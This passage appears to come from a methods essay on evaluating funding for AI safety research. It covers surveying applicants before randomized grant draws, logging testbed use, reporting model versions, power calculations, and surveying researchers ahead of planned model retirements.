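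Before the draw, the funder should survey every applicant about current projects, hours spent on safety research and the resources they would use if they lost. Answers to the last question are direct but imperfect evidence of the counterfactual. Losers have little reason to answer later surveys, so the budget should include payment for their time. The funder can also make consent to follow-up a condition of applying, at no cost.

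Hosts should log use separately for each testbed, because downloads of a whole library can't show which evaluations people ran. Grant holders should report the exact version of every model they used and the dates of their experiments. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that also covers how researchers accessed the model, whether it is still available, what it cost and how others could repeat the work after the model is retired.

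The funder should also fix the main outcome and the length of follow-up in advance, and do the power calculation at the same stage. Counting papers over two years may be too slow for a resource that is obsolete in one, so the funder could count experiments completed within six months and use papers as a secondary outcome. To detect a 20 percent rise reliably, the testbed study would need about 95 testbeds in each group, or about 470 if the variance were five times as large. A funder with 20 testbeds can still learn something by pooling results with other libraries, if they all use the same definitions.

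OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. It also plans to stop letting users create new fine-tuned models on its self-service platform on 6 January 2027, and to remove the main versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January. Anyone who wants to study these losses needs to survey the affected groups beforehand about what they are working on and what they expect to do next.
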